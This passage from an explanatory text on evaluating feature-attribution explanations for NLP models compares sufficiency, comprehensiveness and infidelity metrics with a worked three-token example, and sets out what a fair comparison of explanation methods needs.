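Suppose that two methods had faced the same frozen model, with the same rationale sizes. Their ranking could still depend on the criterion. Shanklin and colleagues' proof that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict also covers infidelity, a third criterion that checks whether a method's scores predict how much the output changes. If $\phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ is a random change to the input and $s$ is the model's support for its prediction, then

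$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(\phi^\top I - (s(x) - s(x - I))\big)^2\right]$$

The earlier three-token model illustrates the conflict. Its support for the negative label on "good, not, dull" is 3. One way to score each token is by the drop in support when it alone disappears, which gives 2 for "good", 4 for "not" and 1 for "dull". Shapley values are 0, 2 and 1. For the table, $I$ deletes one token at random, and the rationale contains the two highest-scoring tokens:

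| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletions: 2, 4, 1 | 0 | {not, good} | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values: 0, 2, 1 | 2.67 | {not, dull} | 2 | 5 |

Single deletions score best on infidelity and sufficiency, and Shapley values score best on comprehensiveness. All the numbers are exact, so the disagreement between the metrics doesn't come from noise, unfamiliar inputs or poor training.

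Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and sort them into three groups. Some check whether scores predict changes in the output, some whether disturbing the chosen features lowers the output, and some whether those features support the output when the rest are changed or removed. They argue that a faithful explanation must be accurate, but that a list of tokens alone doesn't make a specific claim. It could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and each claim needs a different test. On this view, evaluators should choose a test that fits how people will use the explanation instead of looking for one correct metric.

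Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. The reasons must reflect factors that the lender actually scored, but the rules allow different methods for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and reporting the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices justifies some parts of this procedure but leaves other choices open, which the method's mathematical properties alone don't settle.

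The loss used in training commits the developer to a claim about the words the explainer selects. An explainer trained only on sufficiency finds words that are enough for the prediction. If a user wants to know what to change to get a different decision, low comprehensiveness is a failure, even if the explainer does exactly what it was trained to do.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every method should explain the same frozen model. This rules out comparing UNIREX's retrained classifier with integrated gradients on an ordinary one. It also rules out relying on remove-and-retrain tests such as ROAR, which delete the top-ranked features throughout a dataset and train a new model on what remains. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR can only evaluate large sets of explanations together, not the explanation of a single decision. The new model may also learn from words that the original ignored.

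A comparison should use rationales of equal size and cover several sizes, because the ranking of methods can change with size. In *ICE*'s tests of GPT-2 on German text, gradients had a higher win rate than attention when both kept 10% of the tokens (54.5% versus 47.2%). When both kept 50%, attention had the higher win rate (66.6% versus 42.0%). The comparison can still include an explainer that chooses its own length, such as DiffMask, if every other method keeps the same number of tokens as that explainer on each input.

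Random rationales of the same size should go through the same test, to measure how much removing arbitrary text changes the model's output. A method that scores better than these rationales has found something about the model. Random search is a harder baseline because it uses the score to pick the best of many random sets. A method that scores worse than random search may still be useful if it is much faster, or if the search gets its better score by exploiting flaws in the metric.

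At least one test intervention should be absent from training. Developers who train an explainer with mask symbols could test it by filling the gaps with words from other reviews. Those who train only on sufficiency should also test necessity. Changing only the replacement rule is a weaker check, because a rationale that omits half of the redundant evidence can pass a sufficiency test under many rules. The planted shortcuts and access policy described earlier test for such omissions more directly.

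The computation budget should include training and be large enough for each competing method to work properly. UNIREX's lead over integrated gradients was several times larger when integrated gradients used 3 steps than when it used 50. Researchers should also tune the trained explainer and report its results when it fails. If Hase and colleagues had published the numbers from their early experiments, those results might have been among the most informative evidence on this question.
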